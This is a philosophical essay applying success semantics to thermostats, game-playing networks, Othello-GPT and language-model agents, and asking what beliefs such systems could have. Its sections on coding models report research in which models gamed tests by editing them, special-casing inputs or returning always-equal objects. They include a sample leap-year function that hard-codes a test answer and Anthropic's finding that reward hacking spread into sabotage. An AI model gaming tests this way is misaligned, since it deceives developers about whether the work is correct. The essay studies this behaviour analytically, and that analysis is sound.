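Success semantics is a theory of what beliefs are about, and it may not determine which agents have them. A thermostat switches on the heating when a metal strip cools and bends. This warms the room to the set temperature only if the room is colder than that, so the theory seems to give the strip's bend a truth condition. A bacterium that keeps swimming straight while the sugar around it gets more concentrated does well only if there is more sugar ahead. A lookup table that stores "Warsaw" beside the question "What is the capital of Poland?" gives the right answer only if Warsaw is the capital. If none of these has beliefs, the theory over-generates, meaning it implies beliefs where there are none.

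Ramsey might not have minded attributing beliefs to simple agents, since he was willing to count a chicken's avoidance of caterpillars as a belief. Whyte's theory is stricter because it requires a desire. An ordinary thermostat has no desires on this theory, since a warm room turns off the heating but doesn't reinforce any behavior. But some thermostats learn from past results how early to start heating. Natural selection has also preserved a bacterium's way of swimming because of its results, which is enough for those results to count as success on Shea's theory.

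In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) treat representation as a matter of degree. They accept that robot vacuums such as Roombas may meet some of the usual conditions for representation to some extent, and argue that language models meet them to a higher degree. It is reasonable to treat belief as a matter of degree too, but we still need to know what a system must have more of to be a better candidate for having beliefs.

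### Testing a thermostat

Perhaps a belief has to guide several actions. Suppose a thermostat also closes the blinds and lights a red lamp whenever the strip bends. Its three actions always happen together and serve the same goal, so we learn very little about what the bend represents by comparing them.

A better test is whether the same state leads to different actions when the goal changes. The thermostat passes this test to a small degree. At 18 °C the strip bends by the same amount whatever the dial setting. The heating comes on if the dial is at 20 °C, which is right only if the room is colder than that, and stays off if the dial is at 16 °C, which is right only if the room is warmer than that. Taken together, the conditions for every dial setting give this amount of bend the truth condition that the room is at 18 °C.

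Obstacle conditions are still a problem. In winter, an open window would keep the room from reaching 20 °C or staying above 16 °C. So the thermostat's behavior fits both "the room is at 18 °C" and "the room is at 18 °C and the windows are shut". A person who believed the room was at 18 °C could also write the temperature in a logbook, and an open window wouldn't interfere with that.

A belief must also be capable of being false. If someone puts a candle next to the strip, the heating stays off in a cold room. This is a mistake if the strip's state is about the room, but not if it is about the air beside the strip. We can't identify an error until we have determined what the state is about, so the capacity for error adds little as a separate test.

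Finally, the state has to help explain the agent's success. A camera may record a room's temperature perfectly, but if nothing uses the recording, it doesn't explain why the room is warm. This test matters for neural networks because researchers can often extract information from a network that it may not use. To check whether the network uses it, they can change the state and see whether the network's actions change to match.

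The bacterium and the lookup table have a weaker claim to belief than the thermostat, because the bacterium uses its state for one kind of action in pursuit of one goal, and each entry in the table produces a single answer. The theory implies that the thermostat has something like a very limited belief, which seems acceptable if the theory can explain why other agents have beliefs with more definite contents.

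José Luis Bermúdez applied success semantics to animals without language in *Thinking without Words* (2003). He holds that we need to attribute beliefs to an animal only if no fixed link between what it senses and what it does would explain its behaviour. For example, suppose one rat has learned to turn right at a junction and another has learned where the food is. Both turn right from the usual start, but when they start from the opposite end of the maze, the first rat turns right again and misses the food, while the second turns left and reaches it. If the second rat also uses what it knows about the maze to find water when it is thirsty, we have some reason to think it has a belief about the maze.

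### Two agents in a grid

We can make the difference exact with a three-by-three grid. A wall fills the middle column except for a gap at the top. Food is in the bottom right corner and water is in the bottom left.

One agent has a separate response for every square. Starting from the water, it goes up, up, right, right, down and down, and reaches the food. To get back to the water, it needs new responses: up, up, left, left, down and down. The new response differs from the old one on all five squares between the two corners, so what it learned about reaching food doesn't help. Its response of going up from the water succeeds only if the gap is at the top, the rest of the route is clear and there is food at the end. The agent never uses this response for anything else, so all three requirements remain part of the response's success condition.

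The other agent has an internal state m and works out its route from m and its current goal. It can also shelter in the gap. These are the conditions that its trips depend on:

| Goal and starting point | Gap at the top | Food at bottom right | Left column clear | Right column clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, from bottom left | needed | needed | needed | needed |
| Water, from bottom right | needed | – | needed | needed |
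| Shelter, from bottom left | needed | – | needed | – |
| Shelter, from bottom right | needed | – | – | needed |

Only the gap's position affects all four trips, so the truth condition of m is that the gap is at the top. If someone moves the gap to the bottom, all four trips fail for the same reason, and correcting m fixes them all.

A bigger lookup table could imitate this agent by storing a response for every combination of square and goal. But changing one entry in the table would alter only one step towards one goal, while changing m would alter every trip. According to success semantics, a state gets its content from the actions it would cause. Only the agent with the map has a single state that causes all these actions.

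*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof uses the agent's policy and goals to recover the model, much as success semantics uses actions and desires to recover beliefs. But the information is in the policy as a whole, so the big table would seem to satisfy the theorem too. We therefore have to look inside an agent to find out whether it has a state like m.

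### Plans for pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so a wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game through reinforcement learning, without a built-in component for predicting the effects of its moves.

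The researchers used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's internal activity. For each square, the probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. The predictions improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, as one would expect if the agent was using the time to improve a plan.

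To check that the agent used this information, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the agent's internal activity to represent the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90–99% of cases and pushed a box along a long route in 56–81%, depending on which layer they altered. Alterations based on random probes worked in only 4–34% of cases.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the plans of a similar network to particular channels, each a grid of activity laid over the board. Erasing what 59 of these channels had stored from the previous step cut the proportion of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

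A plan is closer to an intention than to a belief, because it concerns what the agent is going to do. But the connections between the channels encode how each move changes a position, which is a fact about the game. The network uses the same connections wherever the boxes and targets are. It had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it could solve a 40 × 40 level after the researchers strengthened these connections by a factor of 1.4. The variety of levels partly makes up for the lack of varied goals in fixing what the network's states are about. But the agent only ever tries to get boxes onto targets, so its states have less definite contents than they would if it could also use them for other goals, such as trapping a box in a corner.

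*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) reports that in an agent trained on the survival game Crafter, the critic (the part that estimates future reward) also learned an implicit model of the game. The evidence comes from changing one detail of a situation at a time and recording how the critic's estimate changed. But the critic doesn't choose the agent's moves, so this is weaker evidence of belief than the Sokoban experiments, in which changing the agent's plan changed its actions.

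### A chess network that finds the right move and plays another

Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search, using about 22,500 difficult puzzles that it solved correctly. They replaced the network's activity on one square at a time with activity from a slightly different position, and measured the effect on the probability it gave to the right first move. On the square where the player's second move would land, the effect was on average equivalent to cutting that probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect on any of 61 less relevant squares was equivalent to a cut from 50% to about 37%. A probe could also identify the second move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025),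 in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead.

Looking ahead doesn't always determine what the network plays. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first in the middle layers but not in the final output. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. The network usually played a quiet move where the solution was a sacrifice or some other forcing move, and steering it away from safe play recovered the solution in 71.7% of the puzzles. The part of the network that predicts who will win rated the position after the right move higher in 97.0% of the puzzles.

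These puzzles are awkward for success semantics because, if the network wants to win, it has a state that represents the winning line but doesn't act on it. Since belief and desire trade off, we could say instead that it wants to play safely, but its own prediction of who will win counts against that. Perhaps the state is a belief that some habit overrides, as when a person who knows the light switch has moved still reaches for the old place. The theory can allow for this as long as the state guides the move in most positions.

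Leela isn't a pure case of learning from results either. As Sandmann and colleagues explain, the part that chooses moves learns to match how often the search tried each move. Only the part that predicts the winner learns directly from results, although the two parts share most of the network and the predictions guide the search.

### Learning a board without trying to win

A network can learn to represent a game board without rewards or records of good play. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT to predict the moves in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Their probes then identified the contents of the squares with an error rate of 1.7%, against about 26% for an untrained network. When they trained it on championship games instead, the error rate was 9.4%. That doesn't show that random games are better, because there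 were only about 112,000 championship games to train on.

Later work strengthened the result. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used simpler probes to read the board with up to 99.6% accuracy. When they edited the model's representation of a square, its predictions averaged 0.10 errors measured against the edited board, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found the board layout in seven language models trained on Othello moves.

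So rewards for results aren't the only way to produce states that track a situation and guide behaviour. This doesn't refute the narrower claim that such rewards can set a different standard of success, as in the example of Australia's capital. We can't test this claim with Othello-GPT, because every move in its random games was legal, so success at predicting the record couldn't be distinguished from success at following the rules.

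Othello-GPT also uses its board representation for only one purpose, predicting legal moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) cites evidence that this representation is fragile when two boards allow the same legal moves, and argues that squares with no effect on the next legal move get less direct training. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the model often computes the legal moves before it represents the whole board correctly. A player who also wanted to count the discs or plan a capture would use the other squares too, and on success semantics those uses would make the content of the player's board representation more definite.

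### Language models that know better than they act

Two 2026 studies looked for similar states in language models acting as agents. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids written as text. They trained a probe to reconstruct the model's internal map. The map was about 70% accurate and tended to blur the positions of the agent and the goal. The researchers then worked out which moves would be best if the blurred map were correct.

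On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on its own map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% would have been right on the map. We would expect this pattern from an agent with false beliefs, whose actions fail but would have succeeded if the beliefs had been true. The evidence is suggestive rather than strong. Two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so some of the agreement is probably chance, and the real grid predicted the moves slightly better than the map did, at about 87%. Also, altering the model's activity in a single layer didn't change its moves, and only altering all the layers at once did.

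The model also had some trouble with goals. When the grid contained a useless key, the model collected it in 17% of runs, a little like the agent that kept collecting keys after it had enough for every chest.

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied the same model and two versions of Qwen2.5, and found mistakes that a false map can't explain. The agents moved through 5 × 5 grids, seeing only the neighbouring squares, or shopped on a simulated website. A probe identified the best available action from the models' internal activity.

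| Share of decisions | Grid | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right, model's choice wrong | 34–58% | 40–44% |
| Probe wrong, model's choice right | 0.1–2% | 8–13% |

The models contained the information they needed but often chose a worse action. When Luo and colleagues pushed the models' internal activity in the direction the probe used, the choices changed little and inconsistently. They had more success with a direction learned from how the activity changes when one action is actually better than another. Combining this direction with the probe raised one model's average shopping score from 0.358 to 0.452.

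The value the probe reads therefore seems more like the camera's recording than the thermostat's strip. It carries the right information but doesn't reliably guide what the model does. On success semantics, such a state is at best a weak candidate for a belief, however accurately a probe can read it.

Goldstein and Levinstein reach a similar verdict about language models in general. They argue, partly from the Othello experiments, that the models have robust internal representations according to several leading theories. They consider it an open question whether the models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. They quote Stalnaker's description of belief and desire as "correlative dispositional states of a potentially rational agent", which implies that nothing can have one without the other.

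They consider instability the most serious threat, because a small change in the wording of a prompt can produce very different behaviour. One reply they suggest is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. But an agent that exists for one conversation may pursue only one goal. On success semantics, its states would then have less definite contents, unless we also count, as Whyte's theory does, what it would have done if the user had asked for something else.

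Goldstein and Levinstein also worry that an agent's goals come from the user's prompt, though prompts can still supply the variety of goals that success semantics requires. Their best evidence for real dispositions to act comes from coding agents, which divide a task into parts, write code across several files, run tests and change their plans when the tests fail.

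## What a program that passes its tests shows about belief

Suppose a developer asks a coding model for a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. A verifier runs the function on 2000, 2023 and 2024, where the right answers are yes, no and yes. In the Gregorian calendar, leap years are those divisible by 4, except that century years must be divisible by 400. A function that follows this rule passes, but so does one that checks only for divisibility by 4, even though it gives the wrong answer for 1900.

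Other rules pass too:

| Rule | 2000 | 2023 | 2024 | 1900 | 2022 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full calendar rule | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Divisible by 4 | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Even | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Either 2000 or 2024 | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Divisible by 4 but not by 100 | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |

Only the rule in the bottom row fails, because it gives the wrong answer for 2000. A test for 1900 would exclude "divisible by 4" and "even", but not the list of two years. A test for another leap year, such as 2028, would exclude that list, but a longer list would still pass. There are 2²⁰⁰ ways to answer yes or no for each year from 1901 to 2100. Each of the three tests halves the number of ways that fit, which leaves 2¹⁹⁷.

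Most of these wrong answers would never occur to a programmer, but believable ones can be common too. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, describe a study by Long and Rinard of systems that repair bugs by trying many changes to the code, called patches. Wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude.

Every function that passes gets the same reward. If four of eight attempts use the full rule and four use the shorter one, all eight pass and GRPO makes no update. If the tests included 1900, GRPO would reinforce the full rule and discourage the shorter one.

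A current model would almost certainly write the full rule, since many textbooks and web pages give it. But much of the code people ask for has no textbook version.

### Three standards of success

Suppose some internal state leads a model to write the shorter rule. According to success semantics, the state's truth condition is whatever would make writing that rule succeed. "Success" could mean at least three things here, and each gives the state a different content.

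| What counts as success | Does the shorter rule succeed? | What the state would represent |
|---|---|---|
| The tests pass | Yes | That this rule passes the tests |
| The program meets its specification | No | That the Gregorian leap years are the years divisible by 4 |
| The program meets the user's need | Depends on the user | That this rule is right for the years the user cares about |

The shorter rule is good enough for a user who only enters the birthdays of living people, because it is correct for every year from 1901 to 2099. It would also work for a historian studying English records from before 1752, when England still used the Julian calendar and every fourth year was a leap year. The full Gregorian rule would give that historian the wrong answer for 1700.

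The model has made no mistake by the first standard, but it has a false belief about the calendar by the second. The goal itself is in doubt here, because the tests are a proxy for the result the designers want. With obstacle conditions, such as the locked cupboard, the goal is clear and something gets in the way. As long as the proxy and the desired result agree in every training case, the rewards are consistent with either goal.

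### Flies, food and small dark things

Philosophers have a similar puzzle about frogs. As Bergman (2021) explains in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, the state that makes a frog snap at a fly might represent a fly, food, or just a small, dark, moving thing. Snapping at an airgun pellet is a mistake if the state represents flies or food, but not if it represents small, dark, moving things.

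The philosopher Karen Neander noticed that these candidates form a ladder. The frog tracks small, dark, moving things to catch flies, and it catches flies to eat. From a developer's point of view, a model likewise passes tests to meet a specification, and meets the specification in order to give the user what they need. Contents higher on the ladder are less often true but more useful when they are.

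Both ladders seem to extend too far. Neander describes a male hoverfly chasing a female. His ancestors reproduced only when the female was fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs, so a theory that favours the top of the ladder seems to imply that he misrepresents an infertile female when he chases her. A theory that favours the bottom might imply that the frog's state represents only a pattern of light on its retina.

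For a coding model, the equivalent of the retina is the message from which the verifier computes the reward. That message can be wrong about whether the tests passed. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examined SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix real issues in open-source Python projects. It found that the program for extracting results from the test logs often made mistakes, in one case treating the comment "Tests altering of the primary key" as the name of a test. A better program revealed wrong patches that had counted as passing, 64 in one version of the benchmark and 79 in another. Wu and colleagues mention an older setup for repairing the programming language PHP in which the patched software helped determine its own test results.

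Bergman thinks the frog's state really is indeterminate, and that this does no harm. The word "bald" has no exact boundary either, but people can still use it. The indeterminacy is also limited, since nobody thinks the frog represents distant helicopters. This view seems reasonable for frogs, but it is less satisfying for the leap-year function, because a developer would like to know whether the model was wrong about 1900.

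### Trying to choose a standard

One way to choose is to ask which result caused the reinforcement. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* discusses the most common reply to the frog puzzle, which draws on the work of the philosopher Elliott Sober. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the distinction with the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping helped animals survive, so pumping is the heart's function.

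What a function returns for 1900 made no difference to the reward, so it is like the thumping, and that counts against the full specification. But the calendar did make a difference for the years in the tests, just as Poland's real capital explains why "Warsaw" is in an answer key. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the same difficulty with the frog. Responding to small, dark, moving things and getting something nutritious both helped to preserve the frog's mechanism, so there is no single answer to which one caused its selection.

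Neander's solution is that selection can only favour a sensitivity that the animal already has. A frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, so natural selection can't have favoured it for detecting nutritional value. For coding models, the result of extending this idea depends on whether the model can see the tests. When the tests are hidden, as they often are, the model responds to the words of the request, which suggests that its beliefs are about the specification. When it can read the tests, it may be responding to either the request or the tests. Neander meant the idea for perception, though, and a model trained on thousands of hidden test suites could become sensitive to what such suites usually check.

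Another way to choose is to ask what the designers intended, which was presumably a program that was right about every year. This isn't circular, since their intentions don't depend on what the model represents. But the several people involved wanted different things. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that the tests in open-source projects are often written to check one particular change, not to define what any good solution must do. The designers' intentions would also be the same whether the model had written the full rule, the shorter one or the list of two years. We can use those intentions to judge which of these functions are mistakes, but not to explain what led the model to write one.

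A more promising approach is to look at what the policy does in cases where the standards give different results. *How Frogs See the World* suggests a related test for animals, based on which contents fit the best scientific explanations of their behaviour. It concludes that the frog's state should represent something small, dark and moving, rather than frog food. Researchers can create such cases for coding models by changing the tests.

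### How often passing code is wrong

When tests don't match the specification, training rewards programs that pass the tests. Audits of benchmarks suggest that such mismatches are common. Although a benchmark isn't a training run, developers use the same kinds of tests to check programs during training.

*UTBoost* used extra tests written by a language model to find patches that passed the original tests but behaved differently from the developers' fix. Two of the researchers reviewed the differences by hand. One issue was a request for a curve-fitting function that could handle missing data. An AI-written patch passed the original test, which left out values from both inputs at once, but crashed when only one input had a gap. The single gap is the equivalent here of the year 1900.

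Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for weaknesses more aggressively by having language models write subtly wrong patches that passed, then write tests to catch them. In one task, 25 patches by AI agents had passed because the original test tried only text passwords, never a number. Across the benchmark, the new tests cut the leading agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%.

In *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench screened by human programmers. An automated auditor then searched for inputs on which each passing patch behaved differently from the developers' fix, and after this audit only 58.2% of the tasks still counted as solved.

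METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether code meets a user's need. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects whether they would accept AI-written patches.

| Audit | Patches that had passed | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| *UTBoost*, SWE-bench Lite | 599, all on 23 tasks with weak tests | 28% wrong |
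| *UTBoost*, SWE-bench Verified | 584, all on 26 tasks with weak tests | 16% wrong |
| *SWE-ABS*, 30 leading agents | 11,041 | 20% failed stronger tests |
| *SWE-Proof*, Claude Opus 4.8 | 425 | 32% differed from the developers' fix |
| METR, five models from 2024 and 2025 | 265 | About half not good enough to accept |

These percentages aren't directly comparable. The *UTBoost* figures cover only tasks already known to have weak tests, so the rate over all tasks would be lower. METR's figure accounts for the maintainers accepting only 68% of the human patches that their projects had adopted. Some of the maintainers' objections were about style rather than a failure to meet the specification. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get feedback and try again.

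A patch that differs from the developers' fix may still be right. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches had different code from the developers' fixes. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken, some because the tests miss part of the request and others because they enforce details that weren't in it. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, so they must be passing some of the broken ones.

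Replacing the tests with a formal proof would close part of the gap, because a proof covers every input that the specification allows. But the specification would then be the proxy. If it covered only the years from 1901 to 2099, the shorter leap-year rule would pass with a valid proof. Ma and colleagues found that this kind of omission was the main weakness when Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own specifications, and only 56% of those specifications passed their audit. They also note that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches what people meant.

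### Tests that contradict the specification

Code that passes its tests can be wrong by accident. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) instead examines what models do when they can tell that the tests conflict with the specification. It altered the tests so that no correct program could pass. The "one-off" version changed one expected answer, as if the leap-year tests expected a yes for 2023. The "conflicting" version added a test that contradicted an existing one, as if the tests expected both a yes and a no for 2023. The models could read and edit the tests, but their instructions gave the specification priority, so they could pass only by violating the specification.

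GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on shorter programming problems. Some models edited the tests. Others returned objects that counted as equal to anything, tracked how many times a function had run so that it could return different outputs for the same input, or added special cases for the test inputs.

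GPT-5's pass rate depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. On versions of the shorter problems whose tests conflicted with the specification, the rate fell from 92% under loose instructions to 1% under instructions to stop and explain any flawed test. The loosest instructions told the model to follow the specification "and pass all tests". It couldn't do both, so when it passed the tests it was partly following instructions. But the rate was still above 85% under instructions that didn't ask it to pass the tests.

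These models were from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. But METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents in one evaluation still tried very hard to find out how the scoring worked.

### Two readings of the cheating

On one reading, these results show that the model's states are about the tests. When the tests conflicted with the specification, GPT-5 usually did what would pass the tests rather than what the specification required. If the same states guide its work on ordinary tasks, then even there they are about what will pass the tests, not about leap years or missing data.

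But this is too quick an inference from what the model was trying to do to what it believed. As with the agent that ran past the coin, we can infer a belief from the behaviour only once we know the goal. For example, a student who writes what the examiner wants to hear may know that it is false.

The special cases point to the other reading, on which the model represents the tests and the specification separately. A leap-year function that cheated in this way might look like this:

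```
def is_leap(year):
    if year == 2023:
        return True
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

The model added the exception for 2023 to pass the altered test, while the last line gives the right answer for every other year. It would be hard to explain why the model limited the exception to one year unless it distinguished the answer that passes the test from the one that is correct by the calendar.

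The other methods are weaker evidence for this reading, because a model can edit a test or return an object that equals anything without having the right answer. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods. A model could also produce a special case in two separate steps, first writing the usual function and then, after getting an error message, adding whatever makes the message go away. Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions raised the average rate of cheating on those tasks from 33% to 38%, so repeated feedback explains only a little of the cheating.

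Letting the models stop and ask for human help gives better evidence. With that option, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with fairly little loss of performance on the original tasks. To ask for help mainly when the tests are faulty, a model has to be sensitive to the conflict. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less, so the result may not hold for every model.

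In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), researchers told a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on some of the company's real coding environments, where it learned to use these cheats. It also began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage other work. When the training prompts described the cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

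Similar exploits earned reward in both cases, so reward alone can't explain the difference. The difference fits the view that the model distinguished what would pass the tests from what the developers had asked for. But the model might only have learned from text that people who cheat tend to do other bad things, which would not require a belief about any particular test.

The model's explanation of its code may not tell us which rule it used to write the code. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut off a small model's written reasoning at different points and measured how much this changed the probability of its final answer. After training with outcome rewards, the reasoning affected the answer less than before on 19 of 40 tasks, and on 18 tasks it made almost no difference. A model could therefore write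 a correct paragraph about century years that had no influence on the function it wrote.

Open cheating is easier to interpret than a program that passes its tests but has a hidden error. If a model special-cases 2023, it has shown that it can distinguish what the test requires from how the calendar works. A model that writes "divisible by 4" and passes may have a false belief about leap years or a true one about what the tests require, or it may just have produced a familiar line of code.

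Wu and colleagues mention a study in which novice programmers also wrote patches that fitted the tests too closely. If a student wrote the shorter leap-year rule, we would normally say the student was wrong about leap years, because they would presumably also say that February 1900 had 29 days. Bergman likewise thinks human beliefs have more definite contents than the frog's state, partly because those beliefs can guide many different actions.

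Researchers could look for the same pattern in a model by asking it how many days there were in February 1900, or by having it write tests for someone else's leap-year function. The model might answer 29 and write a test that treated 1900 as a leap year. If changing one internal state then corrected the answer, the test and the model's own function, that state would be a good candidate for a false belief about the calendar. If the model answered 28 but kept writing the shorter rule, the function would look more like a coding habit than a belief.

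## Whether verified answers give mathematical beliefs their truth conditions

Under success semantics, mathematics is one of the worst places for outcome rewards to fix what a model's states are about. The theory finds a belief's truth condition by comparing situations in which an action would succeed with situations in which it would fail, and a mathematical truth holds in all of them. The primes below 20 add up to 77 in every situation, whereas the rule for leap years could have been different, as it was in England before 1752. Mathematics might look like the best place for this kind of training because its answer keys never go out of date, as long as the words keep their meanings.

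### One truth condition for every theorem

Suppose a builder has a floor that takes 7 rows of 8 tiles, believes that 7 × 8 = 56, and buys 56 tiles. The purchase succeeds if the floor does take 7 rows of 8, none of the tiles is cracked, and so on. Let q stand for all these conditions and p for 7 × 8 = 56. Unlike the earlier belief that a shop was a bakery, p is true in every possible situation, so "p and q" holds in exactly the same situations as q alone. If we hold the builder's other beliefs fixed, the purchase therefore needs nothing else to succeed, and the belief that p gets a truth condition that every possible situation meets.

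Success semantics gives the belief that 2 + 3 = 5 and the belief that there are infinitely many primes the same truth condition, one that every situation meets. If a belief's content is the set of situations in which it is true, all mathematical truths have the same content, and anyone who believes that 2 + 3 = 5 believes all the others too, including those that nobody has proved yet. Mathematical falsehoods also share a truth condition. A builder who thinks that 7 × 8 = 54 will always buy too few tiles for 7 rows of 8, so no situation meets this belief's truth condition, and the same is true of the belief that 9 is prime. Success semantics can therefore distinguish mathematical truths from falsehoods, but it can't distinguish the truths from each other or the falsehoods from each other.

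Two conditions that always hold guarantee exactly the same successes, so success can't determine which of them is a belief's truth condition. A defender could say that the two conditions can still differ, because contents are finer than sets of situations. That may be right, but something else about the belief would then have to determine which condition it has.

### Numbers cause nothing

Theories that explain content by causes also have trouble with mathematics. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf described the problem in 1973, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Benacerraf Problem of Mathematical Truth and Knowledge* reconstructs his argument. Benacerraf wanted mathematical sentences to work like other sentences, so that "17" refers to a number just as "New York" refers to a city. He also thought that knowing a fact about something requires a causal connection with it, as when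 a woman knows she is holding a truffle because she sees it. But most people who believe in numbers think they are outside space and time and have no effects. If they are right, nobody has a causal connection with 17, and it is hard to understand how anyone knows that it is prime.

Benacerraf was tentative about this argument, and few philosophers now accept the theory of knowledge behind it. David Lewis replied that we need a causal connection only with facts that could have been otherwise. Its purpose is to ensure that our beliefs would have been different if the facts had been. Mathematical facts couldn't have been different, so we don't need a causal connection with them.

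Lewis's reply may rescue mathematical knowledge, but it makes a test that was useful for Poland's capital useless here. The test was whether a verifier would stop rewarding "Warsaw" if the capital moved. Any verifier passes the equivalent test for 77, even a program that returns a 1 for the string "77" without doing any arithmetic, because the sum of the primes below 20 can't change. Coelho Mollo and Millière's condition on content, that a state carry information about the thing it represents, is also hard to apply. A thermometer carries information about a room because its reading varies with the temperature, but the sum of the primes doesn't vary.

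### Words, tiles and places in a pattern

Robert Stalnaker treats contents as sets of possible situations. According to Nuffer (2009), in *Stalnaker on Mathematical Information*, he replies that mathematical information is really about the sentences and expressions of mathematics. On this view, the builder learned at school that the sentence "7 × 8 = 56" expresses a truth. That could have been false, because people could have used the symbol "8" for nine.

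The reply suits language models, which take in and produce tokens. It also gives mathematics a version of the Warsaw case. Many mathematicians used to count 1 as a prime. If that usage came back, the right answer to the primes problem would be 78 instead of 77, although nothing about the numbers would have changed. But if a reward for answering 77 makes a model's state about how people use the word "prime", outcome training loses much of its supposed advantage over text prediction, which already depends on how people use words.

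Nuffer rejects Stalnaker's account, using a version of Alonzo Church's argument about translation. Roughly, a child who learns in German that there are infinitely many primes learns the same thing as a child who learns it in English, though the sentences differ. Nuffer thinks this defeats any account on which necessary but informative truths are about language. The objection also suggests testing whether a single internal state leads a model to the right answer in English, in German and in a Python program. If it did, it would be hard to maintain that the state was about the words of any one language.

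Another reply is based on how people use mathematics to count and measure. Gottlob Frege discussed the sentence "Jupiter has four moons", in which "four" works like an adjective. The sentence is not a necessary truth, and astronomers have since found dozens more moons. The builder's belief leads from one claim of this kind, "there are 7 rows of 8 tiles", to another, "there are 56 tiles", and it also leads from 8 weeks to 56 days. Believing that 7 × 8 = 54 would spoil both tiling and scheduling plans, while believing that 2 + 3 = 6 would spoil different ones.

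This seems the most promising reply for simple arithmetic, though it changes the theory. The builder's two beliefs about multiplication and addition still have the same truth condition, but they differ in which other beliefs they connect. Success is also compatible with different mathematical beliefs. Douglas Gasking claimed that "we could use any mathematical rules we liked" and get by, if we changed how we described the world to match. Someone who thought that 7 × 8 = 54 could still order enough tiles by measuring floors in a peculiar way. Beliefs and desires trade off against each other in much the same manner. Counting leaves less room for such adjustments than measuring, since anyone can lay out 7 rows of 8 tiles and count them one at a time.

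A model whose answers are only compared with a key never acts on them the way a builder acts on a calculation when laying tiles. A coding agent is closer to the builder. If its program sets aside 54 memory cells for a 7 × 8 grid, which needs 56, the program runs out of space.

Structuralists hold that a number is just a place in a pattern, so that to be 7 is to come after 6, before 8, and so on. On this view, a model's state could stand for 7 if its relations to other states matched 7's relations to other numbers. The state would need no causal contact with 7, and 7 × 8 = 56 would be about different places from 2 + 3 = 5. But something has to settle which pattern a system's states match. A system that has worked only with numbers up to a million might behave the same way whether its pattern went on forever or stopped somewhere far beyond a million.

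### Getting 77 for bad reasons

Suppose a model answers the primes problem by adding 3, 5, 9, 11, 13, 17 and 19. The list leaves out 2 and 7 and includes 9, which isn't prime. Since 2 + 7 = 9, the errors cancel and the total is still 77. Training with a verifier that checks only the final answer would reinforce the whole response, including the mistakes.

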